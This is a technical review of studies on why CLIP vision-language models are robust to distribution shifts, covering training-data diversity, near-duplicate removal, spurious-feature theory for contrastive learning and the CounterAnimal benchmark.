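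In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the varied web images but removed almost all the language. They took a network that had been trained on the YFCC-15M images alone to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same photo. They then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million photos whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

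The loss and the test-time descriptions also mattered little. Networks trained with various contrastive losses on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness. Some of the more than one hundred variations in the descriptions increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because random guesses are no less accurate on shifted images than on ordinary ones.

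Fang and colleagues ruled out training-set size as an explanation by citing earlier work that found training on random subsets changed accuracy but not effective robustness. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues later found much the same for zero-shot CLIP models trained on 10, 50 and 100 million image-text pairs (*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, 2023).

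Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the remaining factor, its more diverse training images. But diverse data could help by teaching the model features that extrapolate, or simply by including the styles that appear in the test sets.

### Removing close matches to the test images

If CLIP does well on sketches because it has seen very similar ones, removing those from its training data should make it much worse at recognising sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this with LAION in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates, but only 35% of those without a similar image in the training data. This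 doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, since sketches with many similar images on the web are probably also typical and easy to recognise.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from LAION and retrained CLIP. For each sketch in ImageNet-Sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than the closest ImageNet training image was. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between the images' CLIP representations. For example, if the closest ImageNet training image to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.5, they deleted every LAION image with a similarity above 0.5 to that sketch. Afterwards, LAION was no closer to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet's own training set was. They deleted 8.3 million of about 201 million images; the 201 million includes ImageNet's training photos.

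CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy of about 68%, would be expected to score roughly 14% on the sketches. CLIP's lead shrank from about 36 points to about 31, so only a small part of it came from close matches.

This seems to favour extrapolation, but the procedure left many drawings in the data. For example, a sketch of a cat stays if it is less similar to a sketch of a dog than the closest ImageNet image is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that CLIP might have learned to recognise sketched dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

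### Training on photographs only

Some of the same researchers then tried to remove the whole style (Mayilvahanan et al., *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, counting an image as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. They then trained two classifiers to sort the rest of LAION. To find renditions, they used the density-ratio method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues had developed for dividing natural test sets. Both classifiers accepted an image only above a confidence threshold that gave 98% precision on validation data.

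By this standard, renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They still made up at least 6.4% of the version of LAION without close matches to the test sets, so CLIP was trained on many drawings even in the earlier experiment.

Mayilvahanan et al. trained CLIP models on datasets of equal size but different content and tested them zero-shot. They also cleaned the test sets, because some that were supposed to contain renditions included ordinary photographs.

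| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training on photographs alone more than halved accuracy on renditions. The relative drop was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that adding more photographs would eliminate it.

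The photographs-only set lacked both renditions and the many LAION images that the strict classifiers left unsorted, such as collages and photos with large drawn elements. Clear renditions were enough to restore the accuracy without the unsorted images (second row). The unsorted images probably help too, because the random sample did almost as well with a smaller share of renditions (an estimated 8% to 14%, against 23%).

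On shifted test sets of photographs, including ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the photographs-only model had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Its robustness was much lower only on renditions. Seeing drawings in pre-training therefore explains most of CLIP's success on drawings, but not all of its robustness.

Training on photographs helped a little with renditions. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in their training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions. So Mayilvahanan et al. slightly overstate the case when they call CLIP's generalization an "illusion".

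The two experiments on LAION are compatible if CLIP needs to have seen drawings, but not necessarily drawings of the object in the test image.

### Sketches of classes that CLIP has seen only in photographs

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this possibility directly. They started with captioned natural images and added pictures from DomainNet, which shows the same classes as clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They kept the training sets similar in size and tested every model on the same sketches. The models had seen the classes in these sketches (the "test classes" in the table) in photographs.

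| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| All the other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| All the other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| All the other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| All the other styles, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

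Adding clipart, paintings and the other styles, but no DomainNet sketches, raised accuracy from 19.5% to 30.1%. This closed about 43% of the gap to the model also trained on sketches of the test classes, which reached 44.3%. Adding sketches of classes outside DomainNet brought the total to about 70%. CLIP can therefore combine a familiar object with a familiar style to some extent. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this explains why deleting close matches from LAION did so little harm.

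Some of the other styles resemble sketches (doodles, for example, are also line drawings), so the 30.1% is weak evidence of extrapolation to a wholly new style. Kempf and colleagues also added the styles one at a time and found that some helped much more than others, while a few slightly lowered accuracy.

Sketches of other DomainNet classes did not help, probably because they created a spurious correlation in the pre-training data. In the zero-shot test, CLIP chose among the names of all the DomainNet classes. If it was trained on sketches of cats but not of dogs, the sketch style became evidence for "cat", and CLIP could mistake a sketched dog for a cat. From sketches of classes outside DomainNet, CLIP can learn the style without favouring any of the possible answers. The comparison is imperfect because these sketches came from a different collection, ImageNet-Sketch.

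CLIP generalised poorly to doodles even with diverse training data. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles from the other classes. Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, since half of them named the style and might have encouraged CLIP to treat doodles as a separate category. Removing the style from every caption brought the representations of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on doodles from the other classes fell to 0.7%.

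They then compared the parts of the network that mattered most for recognising each class in each style. Doodles overlapped less with the other styles, scoring 0.218 on one measure of similarity, compared with 0.268 for the others. CLIP may therefore have learned doodles as a separate task, which would leave it unable to apply what it learned about dogs from photographs to doodles of dogs. The difference is modest and the evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with the observed failure.

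Kempf and colleagues' results on the role of captions differ somewhat from those of Fang and colleagues. Adding styles to the training data made both ordinary classifiers and CLIP more robust, but CLIP consistently did better, so rich captions may also help. The training sets in these experiments had roughly 0.5 to 10 million images, far fewer than OpenAI's.

### After fine-tuning on wildlife photos

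Ramanujan and colleagues asked which properties of the pre-training data still matter after fine-tuning. They pre-trained networks on different data, then fine-tuned them all on iWildCam, a set of 129,809 wildlife photos from automatic cameras. They tested the networks on photos from other cameras. They pre-trained most of the networks on labels rather than captions because labels are easier to control.

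| Pre-training data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 25,000 images instead of ImageNet's 1.28 million | Lower, but well above training from scratch |
| 5,000 images | About the same as training from scratch |
| 232 broad labels instead of 1,000 | Slightly lower |
| 5 broad labels | Lower still, but above training from scratch |
| Objects only, compared with animals only | About the same |
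| Four times the classes, with a quarter of the images in each | About the same |
| Computer-generated fractals | Much lower than with photos, but above training from scratch |

The amount of data mattered most. Fine-grained labels helped too, but the choice of classes and the variety within each class made little difference.

Exposure to the test content can't explain this pattern, because pre-training on pictures of furniture and tools made networks as robust on wildlife as pre-training on pictures of animals did. Even fractals helped a little, so pre-training must teach some features that are useful for almost any image. General visual style still seems to matter, because fractals did much worse than photographs. Pre-training on 150,000 realistic images generated by Stable Diffusion worked as well as using the same number of real photos, but at about 1.2 million images, the generated ones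 did slightly worse.

The CLIP models that Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned fell on the same line as networks pre-trained on ImageNet, including OpenAI's models, which were trained on more than 300 times as many images as ImageNet has. The benefit of more data must therefore level off, at least on this shift. That makes sense if web data helps mainly by adding styles that ImageNet lacks, since wildlife camera images are photographs, which ImageNet already has.

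Small differences in effective robustness may not mean much here, because the baseline trend for wildlife photos is loose.

The results also depend on the distribution shift. When Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned networks on one DomainNet style and tested them on another, pre-training on ImageNet brought no clear benefit for most pairs of styles. It did help a network fine-tuned on infographics to recognise sketches. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 232 removed nearly all of that benefit, although the same change had done little harm on wildlife images.

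### Noise on handwritten digits

If CLIP depends on what it has seen before, it may do badly on kinds of image that are rare on the web. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) fitted linear classifiers to CLIP's representations of clean handwritten digits and trained other networks from scratch on the same digits. They then added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images.

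CLIP and the network trained from scratch worked equally well on clean digits. The mildest noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With a ResNet-50, this noise put CLIP more than 40 percentage points behind the network trained from scratch. The effect was similar but slightly weaker with a vision transformer.

On rotated digits, CLIP was slightly worse than the networks trained from scratch at small and moderate angles but much better at large ones. Li and colleagues suggest that random noise is very rare in CLIP's training data and rotation is more common, but they did not measure how often either occurs. Their explanation would also fit the good results on upside-down photos.

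The design puts CLIP at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of CLIP's representations, whereas they trained every weight of the other networks from scratch on the digits. The results show that frozen CLIP features can be a liability on an unfamiliar shift, but a fully fine-tuned CLIP model might not do worse than a network trained from scratch.

Li and colleagues also tested photos of 15 kinds of bird with added noise or reduced resolution, and found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet were generally more robust than CLIP. But the photos came from ImageNet, so those networks had already learned the same 15 classes from labelled examples, which may explain most of their advantage.

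Some pre-trained models became much more robust when the training data included mildly noisy images as well as clean ones. For a developer who expects noisy images, adding a few to the training data may help more than using a larger pre-trained model.

### Biases that fine-tuning leaves in place

Pre-training can also teach a model to react wrongly to an image feature. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman and others pasted a tennis ball onto every CIFAR-10 test photo and found that the pre-trained networks strongly favoured a particular class. A chain-link pattern, which resembles another ImageNet class, had a similar effect. Both effects remained after full fine-tuning.

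Salman and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes a bias learned in pre-training. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photos, so that a network trained on them would associate the square with dogs, and then adapted the network to other datasets. If those datasets contained no yellow squares, the network remained sensitive to them, though less so after full fine-tuning than after training only the last layer. If squares appeared at random in all classes, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but training only the last layer did not.

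As in the linear theory, a network best retains what it learned about a feature in pre-training when the fine-tuning data omit that feature. CLIP's success on unseen tints may be a helpful form of the same effect. This comparison is only tentative, because the main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on labels. Several other architectures lost most of their sensitivity to the yellow square when fully fine-tuned, even on data without squares.

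A bias from pre-training can be hard to notice. In an experiment with celebrity portraits, Salman and colleagues pre-trained a network on faces where 80% of the old people were men and 80% of the young people were women. They then fine-tuned it only on women, half old and half young. The network still tended to classify men as old. The fine-tuning data contained no men, so inspecting it would not have revealed a link between gender and age.

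### Support for a model with two training sets

Because support refers only to the task's data, an out-of-support image may or may not have been new to CLIP in pre-training.

Pre-training should help with a style that appears across many classes in the web data, as drawings do, even if the fine-tuning data omit it. If a feature is tied to one class in the web data and missing from the fine-tuning data, a harmful association can survive fine-tuning. If neither dataset contains anything similar, there is little reason to expect pre-training to help much beyond providing the general features that a model can learn even from fractals. All three cases count as "out-of-support", so knowing that a transformation is out-of-support isn't enough to predict whether pre-training will help.

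CLIP's pre-training data probably includes tints and flips, as it does drawings. ImageNet contains few strongly tinted or upside-down photos, but the web has plenty of images with colour filters, stage lighting or the tint of faded prints, as well as photos uploaded the wrong way up. If only one in 10,000 of OpenAI's 400 million training images were upside down, CLIP would have seen 40,000 of them. It might not need an upside-down example of every class, because it can partly combine familiar objects with familiar styles.

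None of these studies counted the tinted or upside-down images in the pre-training data, so prior exposure is a plausible but unproven explanation for the gains on tints and flips. A direct test would remove upside-down photos from a web dataset, train CLIP on the rest, fine-tune it on upright ImageNet photos and repeat the flip experiment. If prior exposure is the main cause, most of the gain on flips should disappear, just as CLIP lost most of its accuracy on drawings when it was trained only on photographs.

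## Theories of spurious features in contrastive training

Web data contains spurious features of its own. Most photos of cows show grass, for instance, so a model could learn to recognise cows partly by the grass. Researchers disagree about whether CLIP's contrastive loss makes this mistake less likely than training on labels does. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proves that it does under certain assumptions. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that contrastive training can still fail badly under slightly different ones. The two papers use such similar theoretical models that we can identify the assumption on which they differ.

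### Similarity as a weighted sum

Xue and colleagues model each image-text pair as coming from one list of features, such as how cow-like the animal is and how grassy the ground is. The image and the caption are different linear transformations of this list, plus noise. Both encoders are also linear, so the similarity of image i and text j is s_ij = x_i · A t_j, where x_i and t_j are the inputs and the matrix A combines the two encoders' weights.

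A simplified loss replaces CLIP's:

L = (average s_ij over mismatched pairs) − (average s_ii over true pairs) + (ρ/2)‖A‖².

The last term keeps the weights small. The first two terms equal −Σ A_kl S_kl, where S is the cross-covariance between the image inputs and the text inputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives A = S/ρ, so training simply copies the cross-covariance into the weights. In terms of features, and ignoring a constant factor, the similarity of an image with features u and a text with features v is approximately

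Σ_k Σ_l C_kl u_k v_l,

where C_kl is the covariance in the training data between feature k in images and feature l in captions.

### Cows vary more than grass

In their first data model, the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for, say, a camel. The core feature, the animal's appearance, has a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ_core. The spurious feature, the ground, has mean a and standard deviation σ_spu, where a is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the training data, a equals y with probability p, and in the test data, a is random. Captions describe both features completely. The comparison with supervised training assumes that σ_core is at least 1, σ_spu is very small, p is close to 1 and the inputs have many dimensions.

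Suppose σ_core = 1, σ_spu = 0 and p = 0.9. The cross-covariance is then as follows.

| | Animal in caption | Ground in caption |
|---|---|---|
| Animal in image | 1 + 1² = 2 | 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Ground in image | 0.8 | 1 |

For zero-shot classification, Xue and colleagues give each class description the average features of its class in the unbiased test data. "Cow" is therefore (1, 0), with zero for the ground, and only the first column matters. An average cow on sand, (1, −1), has a similarity of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 to "cow" and −1.2 to "camel", so the model classifies it correctly.

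The animal has the larger weight because cows differ from one another. The contrastive loss separates each photo from the captions of all other photos, including those of other cows. The grass looks much the same in every photo, so only the appearance of the individual cow can distinguish these pairs. Xue and colleagues call this intra-class contrasting. Training a classifier on labels does not reward telling cows apart, so the variation acts as noise that makes the animal a less reliable clue than the ground.

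### What the captions describe

The advantage depends on captions that describe the individual animal. If only a share π of captions do so and the rest just name its kind, the animal's weight falls from 1 + σ_core² to 1 + πσ_core². The table shows the resulting accuracies for σ_core = 1, σ_spu near zero and p near 1.

| Training | Usual ground | Reversed ground | Random ground |
|---|---|---|---|
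| On labels | At least 99.4% | At most 33% | At most 67% |
| Contrastive, π = 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% |
| Contrastive, π = 0.5 | 95.2% | 63.1% | 79.1% |
| Contrastive, π = 1 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 81.2% |

The limits in the first row are based on a 2020 theorem by Sagawa and others. (The table has 93.3% where the paper has 93.9%, because the paper's formula gives Φ(1.5), which is 93.3%.) No classifier can exceed about 84% accuracy on random ground, because some cows and camels look alike in this model. Contrastive training comes close to that limit but loses accuracy on photos with the usual ground. The spurious tint experiments involved the same trade-off, which training on labels discourages.

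Describing the grass in more detail makes no difference, because it changes only the bottom-right entry of the cross-covariance, which the class description multiplies by zero.

Even with π = 0, the contrastive model does better than the limit for training on labels, so part of its advantage comes from the simplified loss rather than from rich captions. This loss in effect compares a photo with the average of each class. An appendix theorem obscures the loss's contribution because its proof takes Φ(0) to be close to zero, when it is 0.5. The theorem puts the accuracy of supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to decide which images belong together, at 50% overall and almost zero on reversed ground. The corrected figures are 73.9% and 50%, the same as for contrastive training with π = 0.

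### Trees without leaves

A contrastive model can also learn about a class from photos of other classes, which Xue and colleagues call inter-class feature sharing. Suppose every photo labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but some photos of wolves have a bare tree in the background. If the captions mention these bare trees, the model can learn that trees need not be green. A classifier trained on labels learns only that these photos show wolves.

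Their second data model has m pairs of classes. Each pair has a core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size α, which always occur together in training photos of those classes. In photos of other classes, both features appear at a fraction β of their usual size and independently of each other. The description of a class then gives its core feature a weight of (1 + (m − 1)β²)/m and its spurious feature a weight of α/m.

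With α = 10, β = 1/3 and m = 2,000, the weights are 0.112 for the tree and 0.005 for the greenness. Since the greenness feature is ten times as large as the tree feature, bare branches subtract 0.05 from the score, leaving a bare tree with about 0.062. No other class scores above 0.054, so the model classifies the tree correctly. If trees never appeared in photos of other classes, β would be zero, the tree's weight would be 0.0005 and the answer would depend on the greenness.

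Contrastive training reaches 100% accuracy on the unbiased data if

β²m > α²(1 + β)/(1 − β) − 1 + β².

Training on labels reaches at most about 55% accuracy with the same α and β. But the condition is demanding, and here it requires more than 1,792 pairs of classes. Captions must also mention incidental features often enough, about 90% of the time with 2,000 pairs. Below that threshold, the theorem limits accuracy to 50%. Captions that only repeat the label therefore eliminate the gain in this model.

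### Why zero-shot use matters

These results apply only to zero-shot classification. Xue and colleagues argue that fitting even a linear classifier to CLIP's representations is supervised learning, which brings back the reliance on spurious features. *From What to How* supports this with more than 220 failure cases found in CLIP models. Classifying images by text descriptions was more robust to spurious correlations than using linear classifiers on the same image representations, but it did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with writing in images.

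So even if the theory is right about pre-training, it gives no reason to expect protection when a developer fine-tunes CLIP on biased labels. It is consistent with the near-zero effective robustness that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found on the spurious tint.

### Tests with digits and captioned photos

Xue and colleagues used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds to test the role of captions. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits were on one of three shades of blue and the rest were on a shade of red, with the colours swapped for the high digits. In the test, backgrounds were random. Each "caption" was a list of numbers that gave either the exact digit or only its group, and either the exact shade or only its colour.

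Contrastive training was more robust than training on labels when most captions gave the exact digit, and much less robust when few did. Whether captions gave the exact shade hardly mattered. Both results match the theory, although the image encoder was a small non-linear network. But the captions represented the two digit groups by averages of −2.5 and 2.5 and the two colours by −1.5 and 1.5, so the digit signal was stronger than the colour signal from the start.

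For real photos, they used MSCOCO, a captioned dataset with 80 object classes, and 296,801 captioned web images from Conceptual Captions. They froze OpenAI's pre-trained encoders and trained small three-layer networks on top, varying the width from 16 to 8,192 to obtain models of different accuracy. They then measured average accuracy on six ImageNet test sets.

The contrastively trained networks had higher shifted accuracy than label-trained ones at the same reference accuracy. But their reference accuracy was lower, so the two kinds had similar shifted accuracy overall. Replacing the captions with labels made the contrastive networks less robust. In separate runs that trained whole networks from scratch, removing same-class image comparisons from the loss also reduced robustness.

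These results challenge *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, which attributed CLIP's robustness almost entirely to its training images. But the main comparison is weak evidence about the loss, because the encoders had already been trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs. The contrastive networks could also use OpenAI's text encoder, which the label-trained networks lacked. The shifted test sets differ from the training photos in many ways, so better accuracy on them doesn't show that a model relies less on spurious features.

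### A stronger spurious feature

Wang and colleagues start from the same first data model, with the same linear encoders, simplified loss and complete captions. They also assume that the core feature varies more than the spurious one and that p is close to 1. So neither feature variance nor caption content explains why their theorem has a different conclusion.

The difference is in the average size of the spurious feature. Xue and colleagues set it to 1, equal to that of the core feature. Wang and colleagues call it μ and assume

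μ ≥ (σ_core² + 2)/2,

which they interpret as a background that takes up a relatively large part of the image. With σ_core = 1, μ must be at least 1.5. Their theorem then implies that the contrastive model is wrong on about half or more of the photos with a reversed background.

Their proof gives the covariance between the two features as 2μp − 1, but direct calculation gives μ(2p − 1). The correction doesn't rescue contrastive training. An average photo with a reversed background has a score of 1 + σ_core² from the animal and loses μ²(2p − 1) because of the background, so the model misclassifies it if

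μ²(2p − 1) > 1 + σ_core².

With σ_core = 1 and p close to 1, this happens when μ exceeds 1.41. If σ_spu is also close to zero, accuracy on reversed backgrounds falls from 69% at μ = 1 to 45% at μ = 1.5 and 16% at μ = 2.

Feature sharing can compensate for a strong spurious feature. In the second data model, the core feature outweighs the spurious one when choosing between the two classes of a pair if 1 + (m − 1)β² > α². This inequality is much the same as the earlier one, but with appearances in other classes in place of variation within a class. The model in Wang and colleagues' theorem has only two classes, so it leaves out feature sharing across classes. Which result better describes CLIP therefore depends on how strong real backgrounds are compared with how much objects vary and how often captions describe them. Neither paper measures these quantities in web data.

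Wang and colleagues conclude that the CLIP objective offers no additional robustness, based on their experiments and on CounterAnimal, their test set of animal photos. Their theorem does not establish this conclusion. It shows that contrastive training can fail but includes no matching result for supervised training, so a strong spurious feature could harm both kinds of training equally or harm supervised training more.

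### Fine-tuning with captions

One of these experiments used CLIP models fine-tuned on ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class had the background colour assigned to that class. In the shifted test set, objects appeared on colours assigned to other classes. Some models learned from captions such as "a photo of a dog", others from captions that also named the background colour, and others from labels.

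| Training | ResNet-50, reference | ResNet-50, shifted | ViT-B/16, reference | ViT-B/16, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Captions naming the object | 95.7% | 0.8% | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Captions naming object and colour | 94.1% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Labels | 94.4% | 5.3% | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Random guessing would give about 11%. All but one of the models followed the colour almost always, and the other did so most of the time. CLIP hardly relied on these colours before fine-tuning, but neither its starting weights nor its own loss prevented it from learning to rely on them. Naming the colour in the captions did not help either.

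CLIP's text encoder might have encoded these captions poorly, so Wang and colleagues also tried perfect captions, which listed the digit and colour of each image as separate codes. With ten classes and both digit and colour agreeing with the label 90% of the time, accuracy on randomly coloured digits was 73.8% for contrastive training and 75.0% for training on labels. Across 24 combinations of number of classes and correlation strength, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most about four points.

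However, neither set of captions described how one dog or one handwritten 3 differs from another. This means π was zero in Xue and colleagues' theory, which therefore predicts little benefit from intra-class contrasting in either experiment. The results don't show what would happen with detailed captions, but they still matter to developers, who often fine-tune with short captions like these.

Detailed captions can also introduce shortcuts. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added meaningless identifiers to both the images and the captions of the captioned datasets MSCOCO and Flickr30k. A fine-tuned CLIP model and a smaller model trained from scratch both learned mainly the identifiers and neglected the rest of the scene. Two methods for reducing shortcut learning helped only partly. The contrastive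 loss favours any feature that helps match images with captions, whether or not it belongs to the object.

The simplified loss doesn't capture this neglect. It weights each feature by its covariance, so one feature never displaces another. With CLIP's real loss, a model that can match every pair by its identifiers can lower the loss only a little further by learning about the objects.

### Colour casts that captions leave out

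Neither theory covers tints explicitly, so applying them to tints is an inference. Captions may describe a car as red, but they rarely mention a reddish tint over the whole photo.

In the linear models, a model can learn to use the tint even if no caption mentions it. The weight that the description "goldfish" gives to an orange tint is the covariance between the tint in images and the goldfish in captions, which is positive if goldfish photos often have an orange tint. Captions that describe individual goldfish would reduce the model's reliance on the tint, but a strong enough tint would still determine the prediction. With p = 0.9 and σ_core = 1, the tint would outweigh the appearance of an average goldfish once μ exceeded 1.58. It's unclear what value of μ corresponds to the 25% tint in the ImageNet experiments.

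If tints are unrelated to the subject, as they would be if people applied colour filters to all kinds of photos, the covariance is zero and the model learns to ignore them. This would help explain why CLIP is robust to an unseen tint.

A more recent theory suggests that a model would ignore an unmentioned tint in both cases. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse a loss that brings each image's representation close to its caption's while spreading the representations out. They prove that, at the optimum, the representations exclude any feature that captions omit, even one correlated with features that captions mention. If the image encoder responded to the tint, its representation could not match the caption's, because the caption contains no information about the tint.

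The theories conflict partly because the simplified linear loss gives the tint a weight even when the goldfish alone is enough to match the caption. But Cai and colleagues assume unlimited data and images from which a model can recover every feature exactly. When a goldfish is small or blurred, an orange tint helps predict the caption, so using it can lower a real CLIP model's loss. Their loss can also have different optima from CLIP's.

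Mentioning the tint in the captions would probably not fix the problem. In the linear models, it would not change the tint's weight in the class score, and in the theory of Cai and colleagues, it would make the representation encode the tint.

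## Tests of CLIP models without fine-tuning

A zero-shot CLIP model is not fine-tuned, so any spurious features it uses must come from its web pre-training data or the wording of the class descriptions. Researchers look for such features by testing zero-shot models on objects in unusual surroundings. The best-known test, CounterAnimal, seems to show that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ordinary networks trained on ImageNet's labels ("ImageNet models" below). Later studies also find that CLIP uses backgrounds, but differ on how much of the result this explains.

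### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal because most existing robustness tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They collected 300 to 800 recent photos per animal from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings, and removed mislabelled or unclear ones. They labelled each remaining photo's background by hand, choosing from 14 categories such as water, grass and snow.

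The final photos were selected using a zero-shot CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs, which had to pick one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names for each photo. An animal was kept only if the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photos with the highest-accuracy background formed the "common" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "counter" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 common photos and 5,926 counter photos. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass.

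*Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* sorted animal images into common and counter groups by accuracy, although its project page describes the common group as animals on frequently appearing backgrounds. The group names don't always fit, since scorpions count as common indoors and counter outdoors.

### CLIP and ImageNet models at equal accuracy

All the CLIP models did worse on the counter group, losing 9 to 30 points, while the ImageNet models lost 8 to 20. With the same ViT-B/32 architecture, OpenAI's CLIP model lost 23.5 points and an ImageNet model lost 15.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these spurious features.

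However, the ImageNet ViT-B/32 was also more accurate on the common photos (79.8% against 69.1%), and more accurate models tend to lose less accuracy. A fairer comparison, similar to effective robustness, pairs models with nearly the same accuracy on the common photos. In the model names, B, L, H and bigG are sizes in increasing order, and the number is the width in pixels of the square image patches. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are filtered sets of web images and captions.

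| CLIP model | Common | Counter | ImageNet model | Common | Counter | CLIP's difference on counter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI data | 73.1% | 56.6% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% | +0.4 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% | −2.9 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% | −7.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI data | 85.4% | 70.3% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | −4.7 |
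| ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | −4.4 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | −1.6 |

CLIP still does worse in most of these pairs, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' own effective-robustness check. But the disadvantage ranges from zero to about seven points, and it is largest for the model with the same architecture as the one used to select the photos.

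Some of the CLIP models' disadvantage comes from the wording of the text descriptions. The main results used a single description, "A photo of" followed by the class name. With the set of descriptions that OpenAI uses for its own models, the drop in accuracy from the common group to the counter group shrank from 15.1 to 12.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. With the same set, the best CLIP model, a ViT-H/14 trained on the filtered dataset DFN-5B, scored 92.2% on the common group and 88.0% on the counter group. This drop of 4.2 points was smaller than that of any ImageNet model tested.

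Class names can also contain hints about the background. The model used for selection recognised 68.9% of water snakes in water and 1.2% of those on the ground. The word "water" may have made the description match scenes with water. ImageNet models don't have this problem because they don't take class names as input.

Larger CLIP models had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 24.2 points for ViT-B/32, 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. Increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion LAION pairs reduced the drop for ViT-L/14 only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. Filtering the data helped more, since the same architecture trained on DataComp-1B had a drop of 9.4 points. As before, part of these improvements reflects higher overall accuracy.

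### Selection by CLIP's own errors

Choosing the backgrounds on which a model does best and worst guarantees that that model will show a drop. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on each of two backgrounds, and it is tested on 100 photos of each. Chance alone would produce a difference of more than five points about 40% of the time.

Chance can't explain most of the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal, because the model used for selection dropped by at least ten points on each of the 45 animals. CLIP models that played no part in the selection also show clear drops. But Wang and colleagues used the same photos for selection and testing. If the counter photos of an animal happened to be taken from further away, other models would also do worse on them, whatever the background. A second set of photos with the same animals and backgrounds would have been a better test.

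Choosing the backgrounds by CLIP's errors makes the comparison with ImageNet models one-sided. Wang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to test CLIP's particular weaknesses. If they had used an ImageNet model's errors instead, CLIP would probably have looked better. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has some weaknesses that ImageNet models share to a lesser degree, but not that CLIP relies more on spurious features overall.

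### Backgrounds or harder photos?

Photos with different backgrounds often differ in other ways too. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) points out that birds photographed in the sky are usually in flight, farther from the camera and in a very different pose than birds on the ground. It also reports that CounterAnimal contains many duplicates and photos in which the animal isn't visible.

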